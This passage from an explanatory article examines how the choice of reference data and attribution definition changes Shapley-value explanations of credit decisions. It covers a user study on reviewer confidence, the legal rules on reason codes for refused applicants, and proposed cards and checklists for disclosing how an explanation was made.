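Using more reference cases makes explanations more consistent, but it is slow. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of explanations with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. Explaining the 9,000 predictions once with 100 cases took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. For a sum of trees, TreeSHAP's exact algorithm makes it practical to use a much larger reference set.

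A lender could also fix the random seed so that the software always draws the same 100 cases. Every rerun would then give the same answer, but that answer would still depend on one arbitrary sample.

### Stable answers to a different question

Another option is to choose the reference cases more carefully. The method Compress Then Explain picks a small set of cases that resembles the full data as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different top features from 42.9% to 32.0%, but it made no improvement on the two small datasets.

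Clustering seemed to work much better. The k-means method sorts the training data into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each as a reference case. Chen and colleagues mention clustering as a way to cover the data better when only a few reference cases are practical. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, clustered reference data gave nearly the same explanation on every run.

Those explanations were often far from the ones they were meant to approximate. Hwang and colleagues compared them with explanations that used the whole training set as reference data. For the decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons when the reference data was clustered, but in only 6% when it was a random sample. Across all five types of model, the figure for clustered data ranged from 78% to 90%.

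A cluster's centre combines the typical value of each feature, so it may not match any real case, and it leaves out the variation within the cluster. A baseline at the mean of the data has the same problem. Replacing the full data with cluster centres changes the game whose Shapley values are computed, and reruns with k-means give consistent results for that changed game. A developer who tested only whether reruns agree would therefore choose k-means, even though its results were furthest from the full-data answer.

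The comparisons for neural networks are less certain than those for tree models. Hwang and colleagues produced the neural networks' sampled and full-data explanations in separate runs, and the model outputs implied by the two sets of attributions differed by up to 0.22 for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. The reference data may therefore not explain the whole gap. The tree models didn't have this problem, so the decision-tree result is the strongest evidence against clustering.

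Hwang and colleagues also warn that they didn't control every source of randomness in the software, and that their standard for a large difference depends on how they modelled random variation. The frequencies in the first table aren't based on that standard, but they vary heavily with the dataset, so 42.9% isn't a general error rate for SHAP. That figure also covers all 9,000 borrowers, most of whom the lender would presumably accept, and includes features that helped a borrower as well as those that hurt, so the share of refused applicants who would receive a different main reason could be higher or lower.

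### What explanations did for people reviewing cases

Stable attributions are useful only if they help someone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by asking 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, to review cases and decide whether each was a risk. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered maternal health, income, two kinds of credit and real card payments.

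For each case, the screen showed the model's score and the data on the person or transaction. Except in a control condition, it also showed a chart of the four largest attributions, with a short sentence about each. The attributions came from one of eight definitions. Earlier sections covered six of these: a baseline of zeros, a baseline of means, uniform sampling, marginal Shapley, the product of marginals and conditional Shapley. The seventh, counterfactual Shapley, fills in absent features from altered versions of the input that would change the model's decision. The eighth, filtered conditional, draws them from reference cases whose model outputs fall in a chosen range, much as Merrick and Taly compared a borrower with accepted applicants.

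Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared how the definitions rank features and found families of definitions with similar rankings. Marginal Shapley and the product of marginals agreed with each other, while the zero baseline agreed poorly with the definitions that use data. Which definition someone chooses within a family may therefore matter little if they read only the ranking.

The next table shows how each definition affected the participants. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of an outcome were 50% higher than in the comparison condition. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation.

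| Definition | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

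No definition reliably improved accuracy. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors between 0.14 and 0.23, so a moderate benefit or harm from any one definition is still possible. If the reviews were spread evenly, each of the nine conditions had only about 415 reviews.

Confidence did rise, most clearly with conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline attributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a serious risk of automation bias, where people trust a system more than its performance justifies. They say in their abstract that explanations consistently increased confidence, but this is too strong because the effects of marginal and uniform attributions were small compared with their standard errors. The analysis also doesn't show whether the extra confidence made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Participants made far more mistakes when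 the model's score was further from the truth, but that result combines all the conditions.

The researchers trained a neural network for each definition to predict the attributions in one step, so that explanations could be shown without delay. They conclude that the differences between conditions come from the definitions and not from estimation error. This is reasonable for most definitions, whose networks identified the correct top feature at least 80% of the time. But the networks did so only 63% of the time for conditional attributions and 53% for counterfactual ones, the two definitions that raised confidence most. Participants in those conditions often saw the wrong feature at the top, so the study provides less evidence about how accurate versions would affect people.

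### Quality scores that don't predict usefulness

Developers often use automatic tests to compare explanation methods because studies with people are expensive. One common test, deletion, removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Insertion adds them back and measures how quickly the model becomes confident again. Other tests check whether a few features get most of the credit, whether small changes to the input change the explanation, and whether explanations differ between inputs on opposite sides of the decision.

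Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt, adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience. No score was positively associated with either outcome. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many designers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

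The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the lowest clarity rating. The filtered conditional version scored best on insertion, on concentrating credit and on distinguishing opposite decisions, but participants found it confusing. This may be partly because they didn't know which definition they were seeing, and the screen looked the same in every condition. A comparison with cases that had a particular outcome could easily confuse someone who doesn't know what is being compared.

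These results mean that a good deletion score is not evidence that an explanation will help its readers. The automatic tests can still help a developer find mistakes in a method. Clarity and confidence are also imperfect measures of usefulness, since people can find a misleading explanation clear.

### Reasons for a credit refusal

The sentences on the participants' screens imitated the reason codes that companies use to meet legal requirements. When a lender refuses an application, a program can sort the attributions, take the few that lowered the score most, and print a standard phrase for each. The choices described in earlier sections then affect what the applicant learns about why she was refused.

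Chen and colleagues cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as examples of the growing demand for explanations. Neither law mentions Shapley values or requires a particular attribution method.

The American rules are more detailed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

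The official interpretation lets lenders choose reasons in various ways, and gives two examples of acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If the score is a sum of points for separate factors, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, calculated with two different sets of reference data.

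The two examples can give different answers, as with this invented applicant:

| | Income | Repayment history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 25 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 30 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 20 | 15 |
| Shortfall from those who just passed | 10 | 20 |

Her main reason is income in the first comparison and repayment history in the second. The official interpretation accepts both methods, as well as others whose results are substantially similar. That standard is harder to apply to a neural network or a tree ensemble with interactions, because these models don't assign separate points to each factor.

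Lenders must report factors they actually scored, which is a good reason to avoid conditional Shapley for this purpose. In the loan example where the model uses only income, a lender that reported conditional attributions as reasons would tell an applicant with a low income and no home that it refused her partly for not owning a home.

Marginal Shapley avoids this mistake, but its estimates may still be too unstable to use. If five runs with different reference cases give five different lists, as they nearly did for the German applicant, a lender would find it hard to defend any one list as the principal reasons. Before sending each refused applicant a notice, the lender could rerun the explanation with different reference cases, and use more of them if the reasons change.

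European law puts more emphasis on what the applicant can understand. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

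Shapley values don't provide that information, as the lender's two cut-offs showed. So a company that wanted to follow the court's suggestion would do better to run the model again on changed data.

### Disclosing how an explanation was made

If several sets of attributions can be correct answers to different questions, a reader needs to know which question the explanation answers. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, proposes attaching a short card to every Shapley explanation, modelled on the cards that developers publish to describe machine learning models. The card has eight fields:

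- the purpose of the explanation
- the person or case it concerns
- the model
- the output it explains
- the reference data
- the features or groups that count as players
- the assumptions about absent features
- any approximation, with its expected error.

Pliatsika illustrates the card with an invented model that decides who gets an audition for a survival show. The model rejected a woman with a moderate amount of muscle. Under the show's rules, a man with the same measurements or a taller woman would have gone on the waiting list. An explanation that used everyone as reference data made muscle the most important feature. Her agent wanted to know why she wasn't on the waiting list, so Pliatsika produced a second explanation, using only people on that list as reference data. Muscle then had no effect, and gender was the main reason. Without the cards, someone looking for discrimination could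 easily mistake the two explanations for conflicting answers to the same question.

Some people would prefer one standard method, which would spare readers these details and make explanations comparable. Pliatsika replies that a standard method also standardizes the question, which may not be the one the reader has. This is convincing for the agent, but less so for lenders. A regulator who wants to compare refusals across banks needs them all to answer the same question. A bank that can choose its reference data could also pick whichever makes its reasons look best, and a card would reveal that choice without preventing it.

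The card also needs more precise entries than those in Pliatsika's examples. The examples list the treatment of absent features as "Independence", which could mean either marginal Shapley or the product of marginals, and these can give different attributions. Similarly, "Population" as the entry for reference data would fit any random sample of 100 applicants. Pliatsika shows, using images of handwritten digits, that explanations based on two random samples can highlight different pixels, so the approximation field should state the sample size and how much the attributions vary between samples.

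Sarpong and Commey's checklist is longer and more technical, and they wrote it for researchers who publish attributions. Its ten items cover most of the card's fields and add:

- which axioms the method satisfies
- the number of samples, the random seeds and the resulting uncertainty
- a check that the attributions change when someone randomises the model or its training data
- at least one test of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
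- known problems that could affect the result.

They show how to fill it in for a tree ensemble that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. The example reports marginal Shapley values from TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference cases from the training data, and describes the computation as exact, with no sampling error. This is true for those 1,000 cases, but the example's description of its reference data suggests that the aim is to compare the applicant with the whole training population. In that case, another 1,000 cases would give somewhat different attributions. An author could therefore complete all ten items without reporting the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. Reporting the range of each attribution over several reference samples, as they recommend, would show this variation.

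The checklist has no separate entry for who will use the explanation and why, which is the first field on Pliatsika's card. The checklist's faithfulness tests include insertion and deletion, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that good scores on these two don't show that an explanation will be clear to people. An auditor could use the completed checklist to reproduce a lender's attributions, but a refused applicant would probably get little from it.

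Both proposals are at an early stage. Sarpong and Commey present theirs as a suggestion that no professional community has adopted, and Pliatsika calls the card a starting point and asks for versions for readers with different levels of technical knowledge. Researchers could next repeat the case-review experiment with and without the card to measure whether people who know what an explanation compares make better decisions or only feel more confident.
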